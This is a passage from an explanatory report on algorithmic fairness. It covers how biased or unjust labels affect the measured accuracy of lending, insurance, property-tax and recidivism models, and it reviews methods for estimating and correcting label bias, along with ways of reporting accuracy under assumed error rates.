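The correction could also make the trade-off larger. Fogliato and colleagues generally found higher arrest rates for white offenders in assault and robbery, so a calculation based on arrests might understate the trade-off for those crimes. The direction and size of the error depend on how often police catch offenders in each group, and court records don't contain that information.

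Corbett-Davies and his co-authors also reported that COMPAS predicted rearrest about equally well for Black and white defendants. This doesn't establish that it predicted crime equally well for both groups. With the catch rates above, if a Black and a white defendant each had a 40 per cent chance of rearrest, the Black defendant would have a 50 per cent chance of offending and the white defendant an 80 per cent chance. The hospital algorithm had the same weakness, since patients with the same score differed in how sick they were.

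One reason given for Black defendants' higher scores is that they are more likely to have earlier arrests, which help predict reoffending. But if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, both earlier and later arrests partly reflect where someone lives.

One of the five authors, Sharad Goel, later examined this problem with Michael Zanger-Tishler and Julian Nyarko in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2024). As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote it, that paper compares someone in a heavily policed neighbourhood with someone elsewhere. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict that the first person is more likely to be rearrested. It will also wrongly suggest that this person is more likely to commit a crime, when the opposite may be true, because people in heavily policed areas build up the same arrest record with less offending.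 Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime, and the three authors conclude that developers should leave it out in such a case.

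## Correct records of unjust outcomes

The tautology argument is weakest where the labels are correct. Ben, in the first section's table, would have missed his payments because his employer underpaid members of his group. A model that approves him is wrong about whether he will make his payments, even though his employer should not have underpaid him.

The three-classifier example illustrates this with one change. The bank's file again lists 50 of group A's 100 members and 30 of group B's as good risks, but this time every label is correct. Another 20 members of group B would default, but would have repaid if their employers had paid them fairly.

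| Classifier | Recorded accuracy | Intended accuracy | Agreement with counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Also approves the 20 underpaid people | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Also approves 20 people from B who would default even on fair pay | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Recorded and intended accuracy are equal because no label is wrong, so any accuracy the bank gives up comes from real mistakes. Approving the 20 underpaid people lowers accuracy by 10 points and produces 20 bad loans. Yet the file's labels are the same as when officers marked down 20 good borrowers. The bank could tell the two situations apart only by lending to people it would normally refuse and seeing whether they repaid.

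Borrowers may bear some of the loss when a lender gives up accuracy for fairness. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria so that more disadvantaged applicants qualify. If many of them lose their homes or go bankrupt, they may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Calling this trade-off tautological would hide a loss to the people the fairness rule was supposed to help.

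### Hellman on compounding injustice

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks that a decision-maker can have a moral reason to depart from accurate data. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that causes the facts recorded in accurate data. She expects the first kind to decline as data collection improves, and complains that scholars have concentrated on it.

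According to Hellman, someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to act in a way that makes the victim worse off. Her clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who applies for life insurance. Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, even if she leaves her abuser, because women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. An insurer that charges her the actuarially correct premium adds a financial harm to the physical one. Better data would not help Amy, because the insurer's estimate of her risk is already correct.

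Hellman extends the argument to an employer who rejects Aliyah because she lacks the skills it wants. She lacks them because the state underfunded her school, though the employer may have no interest in where she studied. Similarly, a lender might stop using income to assess Darnell, whose salary is low because of racial discrimination, and use his credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination at work may have affected all three.

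Hellman suggests that developers look for predictors that injustice has affected less. If such predictors exist, using them should barely reduce the model's performance. If performance drops a lot, she takes this as a sign that the model risks compounding a good deal of injustice. This is close to Cooper and Abrams's idea that lost accuracy can reveal unfairness, but here the lost accuracy had also helped the lender predict who would repay.

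Hellman therefore treats compounding as a reason that stronger reasons can outweigh. She thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, but recognises that an insurer acting alone could lose customers to competitors. So she sees a case for laws that bind all insurers, and cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the principle may help only people who narrowly miss the usual standard.

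Applying the principle also requires some idea of what caused a person's situation. Hellman says decision-makers should act on the best evidence they have, and the reason to avoid compounding injustice weakens as injustice becomes a less likely cause. That could leave a lender with little guidance, since the childhood surroundings that Bakker and colleagues linked to missed payments may result from injustice or from bad luck. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune, as when a parole board counts the imprisonment of a prisoner's father and brother against him.

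### Eidelson's objection

Eidelson agrees with Hellman that accurate selection can be wrong, but doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. Suppose a state uses a personality test that predicts violence to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse affected his personality. The test would be just as useful to the state in a world without child abuse, and other prisoners fail it for other reasons. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same consideration as anyone else who is as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for their circumstances.

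On this view, Amy's case seems different because the insurer uses the abuse itself to set a price, which may suggest that it finds the abuse acceptable. We may also be reacting to Amy's already being badly off, which would matter whatever the cause. Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. The disagreement affects Ben's case because, even if every employer paid fairly, his bank would still want to know whether applicants could repay. If Eidelson is right, the employer's conduct gives the bank no special duty to Ben.

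Eidelson instead argues against purely accurate selection because of its future effects. When disadvantage follows race or sex, it encourages stereotypes, and it can concentrate poverty among people who depend on one another for jobs and contacts. Choosing the people who will perform best tends to preserve this pattern, and would do so even if an employer knew everyone's future performance. Actual predictions make the problem worse because members of a disadvantaged group who would do well often look less like earlier high performers, so a model is more likely to miss them.

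Eidelson's argument would support approving people like Ben only if the loans reduced the inequality. If the loans ended in repossessions, it would support refusing these applicants. The bank therefore needs an accurate forecast of repayment to apply the argument.

### Deciding what to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that predictive accuracy bears on what we should believe, while fairness usually concerns what we should do. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat and still treat the baby, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. In both examples, the right action depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence.

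Accuracy treats refusing someone who would have repaid and approving someone who defaults as equally serious mistakes. A lender that maximises accuracy therefore refuses anyone whose chance of repaying is below one half. But a lender could believe that Ben has a 40 per cent chance of repaying and still approve him, because it considers refusing a victim of unfair pay a more serious mistake than making a bad loan. Its accuracy would probably fall, but it would not have to believe anything false about Ben.

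Hellman objects to treating equally reliable predictions as proof of fairness. In her example, a medical test correctly classifies 74 of 100 people in one group and 73 of 100 in another, and about three quarters of the positive results in each group are correct. But the test detects 91 per cent of the sick people in the first group and only 42 per cent in the second. She still values accuracy, and calls improving it the most promising way to make algorithms fairer.

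### Kasy on whose aims fairness serves

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most fairness measures take the decision-maker's aim for granted. In one example, a company uses a model to predict which employees will contribute most to profits, and promotes them. The company passes over Lakisha because the model predicts that she will have children, and Jamal because it predicts that he will care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no bias, because the model is maximising profits as intended.

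Kasy makes the argument precise with a model of hiring. Let M be 1 if a candidate would be productive and 0 otherwise, and let w be the wage, between 0 and 1. Each hire earns the employer M − w. An employer who knew everyone's productivity would hire exactly the productive candidates. Let R be the profit per candidate that an employer loses compared with this ideal. Among candidates of the same productivity, let g be the gap between the two groups' hiring rates. Let s₀ and s₁ be the shares of all candidates who have that productivity and belong to each group, and let c be the smaller of w and 1 − w. Kasy proves that

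g ≤ (R / c) × (1/s₀ + 1/s₁)

Equal opportunity requires that there be no such gap among productive candidates, and equalised odds requires the same among unproductive candidates too. As R approaches zero, both gaps must disappear. An employer with nearly perfect profits therefore looks fair by these measures even if it hires many more people from one group because injustice left the other with fewer skills.

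Kasy summarises the result as "profit maximization implies fairness", which is true only if the employer can predict productivity almost perfectly. The bank in the earlier example, which knew nothing about individual members of group B, violated equal opportunity by refusing them all. It did the best it could with its data, but its R was still large.

Demographic parity does not use productivity to justify unequal treatment, so Kasy's objection doesn't apply to it. But equal treatment rates need not make people equally well off. A group that starts out poorer can remain poorer even if both groups get the same number of jobs.

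Kasy would instead ask how decisions change people's welfare, and would usually give more weight to people who are worse off. For a loan, the answer depends on how much good it does a borrower who repays and how much harm a default does. Suppose repaying leaves a borrower better off by 3 units and defaulting leaves them worse off by 4. Someone with a 40 per cent chance of repaying can expect to lose 1.2 units:

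0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2

If the borrower loses only 1 unit by defaulting, the same person can expect to gain 0.6. The bank's losses matter too, and Kasy allows for giving them some weight. Someone who cares about the applicant's welfare still needs to know the chance of repayment. Kasy's criticism is a reason to change what the bank does with an accurate forecast, not to make the forecast less accurate.

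### Keeping the forecast and changing the policy

Defenders of accurate prediction make the same distinction. In a passage that Eidelson quotes, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues write that a decision-maker who cares about which groups benefit "should not change the choice of estimator" but should change how they use the estimates, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. In an abstract posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel warns that good risk estimates require carefully choosing and measuring the outcome, and that imposing a mathematical fairness condition generally can't replace this work.

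This approach lets people use one forecast for several purposes. The forecast that would raise Amy's insurance premium could also give her priority for a place in a refuge. If developers lowered her predicted risk to protect her from the insurer, the refuge might overlook her. Hellman's preferred remedy for Amy, a law that stops insurers from charging victims more, avoids this problem because it can leave the forecast unchanged.

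But such remedies may be unavailable. A bank can't raise Ben's wages, and the law may limit how far an organisation can adjust its decisions by group. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn describe a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. No Black candidates passed, and the city ignored the results because it feared a discrimination claim. Twenty firefighters who had passed, 19 of them white and one Hispanic, sued. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that ignoring the results was illegal.

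Forecasts can also help create the differences they predict. Patty and Penn point out that research on fair algorithms usually treats people's traits as fixed, while economists who study statistical discrimination often treat a trait such as skill as the result of investment. People may invest less in skills if they expect employers to turn them away.

Suppose two groups are alike in every way. In each, 60 per cent of people would train for a job if training raised their chance of being hired by 50 percentage points, but only 40 per cent would train for a 40-point rise. An employer sees a test result but not whether someone has trained:

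| | High result | Middle result | Low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Untrained | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If the employer hires people with high or middle results, training raises the chance of a job from 40 to 90 per cent, so 60 per cent train. If it hires only people with high results, training raises the chance from 10 to 50 per cent, so 40 per cent train. Both policies can be accurate, because two thirds of people with middle results are trained in a group where 60 per cent have trained, but only 47 per cent are in a group where 40 per cent have. So an employer who starts with a low opinion of group B and applies the stricter standard to that group will find that the opinion is correct.

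If the employer applies the easier standard to group B, the share of correct decisions about that group first falls from 74 to 72 per cent. Once people respond and 60 per cent of them train, it rises to 78 per cent. An accuracy test on past records would show only the initial loss. The example assumes that people notice the new standard and respond to it, which may take years or never happen. It also doesn't apply to a lender whose decisions don't affect what employers pay.

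### Whether agreement with counterfactual labels is accuracy

A developer could avoid the apparent loss of accuracy by scoring a model against counterfactual labels. The classifier that approves the 20 underpaid people would then score 100 per cent. Favier and colleagues describe fairness as accuracy in a fair world, which might seem to justify calling this score accuracy.

The name suits Ana's case. Her intended and counterfactual labels are the same, and the bank could check them by lending to her. In Ben's case, the bank could lend to him and watch him default, and he would still have the counterfactual label of a good risk, because that label describes what he would have done on fair pay. Evidence about similar people with fair pay could support or weaken the claim, but only with assumptions about cause and effect. (The next section covers ways of constructing such labels.)

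The score also depends on which injustices the developer removes. In the example, fair pay raises the number of good risks in group B from 30 to 50. Suppose fair schooling would add another 15, and compensation for wealth lost through past discrimination another 10. If a classifier approves 50 people in each group, the same predictions for the same applicants match 100, 92.5 or 87.5 per cent of the labels, depending on whether the developer removes only the first injustice, the first two or all three.

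Choosing an intended label involves judgement too. A lender has to decide whether a payment 30 days late counts as a default, but after that, events determine whether each prediction is right. With a counterfactual label, the developer must also decide how a just world would differ from this one. Kasy mentions a related difficulty, that it may make little sense to ask what would happen if someone's race were different, since one might argue that racism has effects but race itself does not. A counterfactual label is easier to define if the developer removes a specific act, such as underpayment, and leaves the person's race unchanged.

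Agreement with counterfactual labels can therefore measure whether a model is right about what would have happened under other conditions, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts what will happen. It may be relevant to what society owes Ben. If the bank calls this agreement accuracy, however, it can report a perfect score for a policy under which 20 of 100 loans go bad. The cost would be easier to see if the bank reported 90 per cent accuracy and explained why it approved those 20 people.

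### Property taxes and depressed house prices

Property taxes show how much the use of a record matters. American assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax roughly in proportion to that estimate. Smith and colleagues treat the sale price as the home's true value. They call an assessment system regressive, and therefore unfair, if it assesses cheap homes at a higher share of their price than expensive ones.

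In each of 2,059 counties, they simulated one model with three property features and another with up to 12 additional features. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. Their finding that the two gains coincide more than 99 per cent of the time is based on these 908 counties and leaves out the other 1,151, where at least one of the changes was not statistically significant. In a separate test, they added neighbourhood census data to existing assessments. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those 238.

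Smith and colleagues also explain why the gains tend to coincide. For two models with the same average error, and for one pair of measures, their formula becomes

change in fairness = ½ × (change in variance of assessments − change in mean squared error)

An assessor with little information values most homes close to the local average. More information increases the variance of the assessments and reduces their error, and both changes make the tax fairer.

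But making property assessments more accurate can also make them less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the most expensive fifth appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners in the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals usually lower an assessment, so they correct many overvaluations of expensive homes while leaving mistakes about cheap homes in place. Assessments can therefore become both more accurate and more regressive.

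The fairness measure compares assessments with sale prices, so a perfectly accurate model is perfectly fair by definition. The simulations show that affordable improvements usually help on both counts, but they can't show whether the prices themselves are fair. Smith and colleagues discuss this limit, citing research in which appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods as much as 23 per cent below comparable homes elsewhere. They also cite an estimate that Black and Hispanic residents pay 10 and 13 per cent more property tax than others for the same public services. Owners in majority-Black neighbourhoods can therefore suffer a "double penalty" of a lower price when they sell and a higher tax rate while they own.

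Suppose a home would sell for $200,000 without discrimination but actually sells for 23 per cent less, $154,000. At a tax rate of 1 per cent, an assessor who ignores the neighbourhood and values the home at $200,000 charges the owner $2,000 a year, or 1.3 per cent of the actual sale price. An assessor who predicts the sale price correctly charges $1,540. Scoring assessments against the price without discrimination would favour the first assessor and cost the owner an extra $460 a year. Smith and colleagues therefore have a good argument that matching sale prices makes the tax fairer even if discrimination has lowered those prices.

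The same price harms the owner when it determines how much they can borrow. A bank that lends up to 80 per cent of a home's value would offer $123,200 instead of $160,000. The record is correct in both cases, and an accurate estimate of it lowers the owner's tax bill but limits their credit.

The tax example also raises a problem for Hellman's definition of compounding. An assessor who looks only at a home's size and age does not use the discrimination or its effects as a reason, so by her definition does not compound the injustice, even though the owner pays more tax as a result. An assessor who takes the depressed price into account does use an effect of the injustice, but to the owner's benefit. Kasy's question of how a decision affects people's welfare fits this case better.

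Neither assessor can return the $46,000 that the owner loses in the sale. Smith and colleagues propose finding the cause of the bias in prices and addressing it directly, for example by hiding sellers' identities from buyers if sellers' race lowers the price. Hiding identities would not help where buyers avoid the whole neighbourhood. If it did raise the price to $200,000, the owner would have a home worth that much, and an accurate assessor would charge the owner $2,000.

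## Estimating and correcting label bias

A developer who thinks discrimination has distorted the labels can try to estimate what they should have been. Cooper and Abrams wrote that there is "no way to splice out the past unfairness" from measured accuracy, and that as far as they knew nobody had tried to model it. They did suggest putting a Bayesian prior on the unfairness, which means assigning a probability to each possible amount of it before looking at the data. In a footnote they warned that such modelling would introduce its own assumptions.

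Researchers had in fact been modelling hidden fair labels for years. *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2018) trained a classifier to predict an unbiased label that nobody had observed. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020) did the same with a different kind of model and cited a 2010 forerunner by Calders and Verwer. But Cooper and Abrams were right about the assumptions, because nobody can tell from the recorded labels alone how biased they are.

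### What the recorded labels leave open

Suppose a bank's files list 30 per cent of group B as qualified, and the officers' only mistakes were to mark down a fraction f of the group's qualified members. Then

recorded base rate = (1 − f) × true base rate

The recorded qualification rate alone is not enough to determine a group's true rate. If 50 per cent of the group are qualified but officers record 40 per cent of those qualified members as unqualified, the recorded rate is 30 per cent. It is also 30 per cent if 30 per cent are qualified and officers record all of them correctly. A million more files from the same officers would not distinguish the two cases.

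A Bayesian prior doesn't solve this problem. If the bank starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, it should still think so after reading every file, because both predict the same labels. The prior lets the bank state its uncertainty openly, but the bank needs something beyond the prior and the files to choose between the explanations.

Applicants' other details help a little. In an earlier example, group B had 60 applicants with promising files and 60 with other files, and the records listed 24 of the first 60 and 12 of the second 60 as good risks. If the officers marked down qualified people at random, the bank can divide each recorded share by 1 − f to estimate how many would really repay:

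| Assumed share of qualified people marked down (f) | Estimated share who would repay, promising files | Estimated share who would repay, other files | Whom the bank should approve in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% | nobody |
| 10% | 44% | 22% | nobody |
| 30% | 57% | 29% | promising applicants |
| 40% | 67% | 33% | promising applicants |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | promising applicants |
| 60% | 100% | 50% | everyone |

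Every row fits the records perfectly, so the bank needs another fact to choose one. It can rule out any f above 60 per cent, because more than 100 per cent of the promising applicants would then have to be good risks. If it assumes that group B is as creditworthy as group A, where half the applicants would repay, it gets an f of 40 per cent, which is the true value in this example. If it knew that every promising applicant would repay, it would get 60 per cent.

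The table also depends on the officers having chosen at random. Choi and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the recorded label depends only on the hidden label and the person's group. They explain that without this assumption, a model could fit the data just as well using a hidden label unrelated to the applicants' details.

Kehrenberg and colleagues ask the developer to supply the true base rate, and acknowledge that it can't be estimated from the data. For demographic parity they recommend the average of the two groups' recorded rates, partly because moving both groups halfway is easier with their method than moving one group all the way. If the recorded rates are 50 and 30 per cent, the average is 40. Choosing it assumes that the officers marked down a quarter of group B's qualified members and passed a sixth of group A's unqualified ones, and ease of training is not evidence that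 they did.

### Reweighting the recorded labels

Jiang and Nachum correct for biased labels by changing how much each label counts in training. The developer supplies the recorded labels, each person's features and group, and a fairness rule such as demographic parity.

Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy this rule. They also assume that whoever assigned the recorded labels was trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their degree of bias allows. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) As before, η*(x) and η(x) are the chances of a good intended label and a good recorded label for someone with features x. Under demographic parity, it follows that the true and recorded odds differ by the same factor k for everyone in a group:

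η*(x) / (1 − η*(x)) = k × η(x) / (1 − η(x))

A developer who knew k could give the group's good labels k times the weight of its bad ones. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted data is then equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different mix of people. To find k, they use the fairness rule:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
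3. Where a group's rate is too low, raise the weight of its good labels and lower the weight of its bad ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the rates are close enough.

Jiang and Nachum leave the labels unchanged. They see this as a legal advantage, since a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after relabelling a random 20 per cent of the training images as the digit 2. An ordinary model was 88.2 per cent accurate against the true labels, the reweighted model 96.2 per cent, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9 per cent. But they supplied the true share of 2s, which a developer with only biased labels would not know. The errors were also mild enough that an ordinary model could have learned the right answers with enough data, because each image still had at least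 an 80 per cent chance of the right label.

Jiang and Nachum had no true labels to test against on five standard fairness datasets. In the COMPAS data, reweighting for demographic parity reduced their measure of unfairness from 0.20 to 0.02 and raised the error rate from 31.5 to 35.4 per cent. But the error rate measures disagreement with labels they assume to be biased, so these figures don't show whether the correction worked.

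If the groups really differ in the share who are qualified, the method corrects for discrimination that never happened. Suppose the records are right, and 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B are qualified. The method still adjusts the weights until the approval rates match, because it infers the amount of bias from the gap between the groups.

The method can also go wrong when the groups are equal but the bias follows another pattern. In the example of the 120 applicants, a factor of about 2.4 brings group B's average chance of repaying up to 50 per cent. The estimates are then 62 per cent for promising applicants and 38 per cent for the others, but the true values are 67 and 33. This is because a constant factor barely affects people who are almost certain to be qualified, whereas random marking-down affects them as much as anyone else. The bank would still approve the right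 people.

It would do worse if the officers had marked down every qualified applicant from Ana's neighbourhood, because there would be no good labels from there to give more weight to. The bank would reach parity by approving more of group B's applicants from elsewhere, including unqualified ones, and would probably keep refusing Ana.

### Writing the bias into the model

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, the developer describes the bias in a short program written in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with a stated probability. One rule might be that applicants who can repay get a good label unless the officer is biased against them, and another that this bias affects 40 per cent of such applicants in group B. A full description of label bias between two groups needs four numbers: for each group, how often people who deserve a good label get a bad one, and how often the reverse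 happens.

The classifier estimates h(x), the chance that someone with features x deserves a good label. The program then converts this into a prediction of what the officers wrote down. With f and e for the two error rates in the person's group,

predicted chance of a good recorded label = (1 − f) × h(x) + e × (1 − h(x))

Training adjusts the classifier until these predictions match the records as closely as possible. The developer then discards the program and uses h(x) alone. With f at 40 per cent and e at zero, a classifier trained on the 120 applicants would produce the table's estimates of 67 and 33 per cent. The procedure does not require the groups to be equal.

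In simulations with 10,000 people and the right error rates, the method was nearly as accurate as a classifier trained on the true labels. It also preserved a real difference between the groups, while standard methods for enforcing demographic parity removed the difference along with the bias.

In a simulation where the true rate of label bias was 30 per cent, accuracy was highest when the assumed rate was also 30 per cent, and small errors in the assumed rate made little difference. This may be because, as in the table, any assumed f from 20 to just under 60 per cent leads to the same approvals. But a bank that assumed 10 per cent would refuse everyone in group B, just as it would with no correction.

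The developer has to get the rates from a source other than the biased labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* rules out learning them together with the classifier, because many combinations of the two would fit equally well. For the student dataset described earlier, the researchers estimated the rates from the students' actual results. The method's good scores on that dataset therefore show how well it performs when someone has already measured the bias.

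The developer must also know which characteristics the bias is associated with. *ProbLog4Fairness* tested this on celebrity photographs labelled for whether the person's mouth was slightly open, using both the original labels and a cleaned version. The errors were associated with smiling, high cheekbones and blurry images. Correcting for all three together improved performance on the cleaned labels much more than correcting for any one of them. A bank that modelled bias by race alone might similarly miss errors related to age or accent.

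### Transforming the data towards a fairer world

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) try to reconstruct data from a "fictitious and normatively desired" world where a protected attribute such as race has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through another variable, such as debt. In this report's terms, they aim to estimate counterfactual labels, so the method addresses Ben's unfair pay as well as the officer's mistake about Ana.

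Besides the data, the method needs a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables affect others. For each variable that race affects, the method finds a person's rank within their own group and substitutes the value at the same rank in the other group. For example, a Black applicant with more debt than 70 per cent of Black applicants gets the debt level that exceeds that of 70 per cent of white applicants. Leininger and colleagues tested two versions that estimate the ranks differently.

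They first simulated 25 datasets along with the corresponding data from the desired world. They trained models on the original data with an increasingly strong penalty for unequal predictions. The fairer models performed worse on the original test data and better on data from the desired world. These models also performed better on the transformed data, which suggests that the transformation had moved the data toward the desired world.

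They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9 per cent of white applicants and 48.6 per cent of Black applicants. They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen refused one. A model trained and tested on the original data scored 0.716, and models trained and tested on the two transformed versions scored 0.712 and 0.713. The gap between the groups' predicted approval rates shrank from about 19 percentage points to about 1.

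Leininger and colleagues conclude that developers no longer have to choose between fairness and performance. The mortgage results are weak evidence for this, because each model is scored against a different set of labels. They also note that the original labels are lenders' decisions, so none of the scores measures how well a model predicts repayment. Nobody can check the transformed labels against the desired world, because it can't be observed.

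As a substitute, they check whether a stronger fairness penalty improves performance on the transformed data, as it did in the simulations. This check can show that the differences between groups are gone, but not that the right people's labels were corrected. Upgrading the wrong 20 people in group B would also equalise the groups' base rates.

The transformation preserves income ranks within each group, which also assumes that discrimination left those ranks unchanged. Suppose one worker in group B earns $30,000 for a job that would pay $40,000 without discrimination, and another earns a fair $35,000. The transformation may raise both incomes, but it keeps the first worker behind the second, although the first would earn more in a fair world.

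Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong causal graph can also leave some effects of race in the data. They chose to treat every effect of race on the outcome as unjust, though their framework allows exceptions. In the mortgage study, they treated gender as an ordinary background variable but noted that it could also be a protected attribute. Someone who drew the graph differently would get different "fair" labels from the same applications.

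### Collecting a better outcome

The three methods can give different results for the same file. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 members, 50 of whom are qualified in A and 40 in B, and the officers marked down 10 of those 40. Jiang and Nachum's method would target equal approval rates. So would the causal method, which might suit someone who wants counterfactual labels but would mislead a bank that wants to know who will repay. *ProbLog4Fairness* would target the correct approval rate of 40 per cent for group B if someone told the developer that the officers had marked down a quarter of that group's qualified members.

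A bank could find this out by lending to a random sample of applicants whatever the officers thought of them. An appendix to *ProbLog4Fairness* works out how many it would need. To estimate an error rate to within ε with 95 per cent confidence, it is enough to have about

n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

people. For an error of at most 10 percentage points, this comes to 184. They must all be members of group B who turn out to be good borrowers, since f is the share of those people whom the officers marked down. If half the group would repay, the bank has to lend to about 370 of its members, and about half of those loans will go bad. To get within 5 points, it needs about four times as many. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random in Spain, so the numbers are realistic for a lender of small loans.

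Once the bank has these repayment records, it can also use them to score its classifiers directly, without a theory of how the officers made their mistakes or an assumption that the groups are equal. A better outcome measure is therefore preferable to any of the corrections when the bank can get one, even for a modest sample.

True labels often can't be observed. A court can't observe every offence, and no lender can observe what Ben would have done on fair pay. Parikh and colleagues point out that label bias is mainly a problem where true labels are impossible or expensive to obtain, and they call correcting it without true labels or knowledge of the bias a "crucial unmet need".

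### Reporting accuracy over a range of assumed bias

A developer who can't measure the bias can still calculate how much of it would change the conclusion. An earlier section showed that intended accuracy can differ from recorded accuracy by at most q, the share of labels that are wrong. For the classifier that copies the bank's records and a fairer one with a recorded accuracy of 90 per cent, this gives:

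| Assumed share of wrong labels (q) | Intended accuracy of copying the records | Intended accuracy of the fairer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 85–95% |
| 10% | 90% | 80–100% |

If a fairer classifier's recorded accuracy is 10 points lower than another's, it can't be the more accurate one unless more than 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. For any two classifiers, this threshold is half the difference in recorded accuracy, because correcting one label can change that difference by two people. One classifier's mistake becomes a right answer, and the other's right answer becomes a mistake. In *ABCFair*'s test on public health insurance, the best fairness method lost 1.3 points of recorded accuracy, so errors in slightly more than 0.65 per cent of the labels could have been enough to reverse the result.

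Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how much undetected reoffending could change the measured accuracy of COMPAS. They assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught and, for simplicity, that the records were right for Black defendants and police had arrested nobody wrongly. Measured against the arrest records, the AUC was about 0.69 for both groups. If 5 per cent of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12 per cent had, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, the range would be 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

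The ends of these ranges are extreme cases in which the hidden reoffenders all have the lowest or the highest scores. Fogliato and colleagues think such cases are unlikely but say they can't rule them out from the data. They also tested the finding that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffend at similar rates. Twenty hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough to overturn it, or 30 if no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at each score could be hidden.

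Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built a general tool for such calculations and applied it to 14 standard datasets. The tool can account for wrong labels and missing people at the same time. When they allowed up to 5 per cent of the labels in an income dataset to be wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population to be missing, a classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds could have violated it by the largest possible amount. Across the datasets, demographic parity was the measure least affected by these problems.

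Fawkes and colleagues also show how easily an assumption can make a range look narrow. When they assumed that hidden reoffending was unrelated to defendants' other details, the range for one error rate shrank to a single number. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, so readers can see which assumption produces the result.

An honest accuracy report would therefore say what the labels record and how wrong they might be. For the fairer classifier in the table, supposing that it approves 50 people from each group, the bank could report the following:

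- The classifier agrees with the officers' verdicts on 90 per cent of 200 past applicants: all of those in group A and 80 per cent of those in group B.
- The bank wants to know who would repay, but has no repayment records for the people its officers refused.
- If 10 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, the classifier is right about between 80 and 100 per cent of applicants.
- Copying the officers' verdicts would give a higher recorded accuracy, but the fairer classifier could be the more accurate one if more than 10 of the 200 verdicts are wrong.

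The bank should also explain where the 10 per cent comes from. If it comes from a random sample of loans, the bank should give the sample size and margin of error. If it comes from assuming that the two groups are equally creditworthy, the bank should say so and show the result without that assumption. If the bank has scored the classifier on labels from an imagined fair world, it should list the injustices it removed and report that score separately from the classifier's accuracy in predicting repayment.
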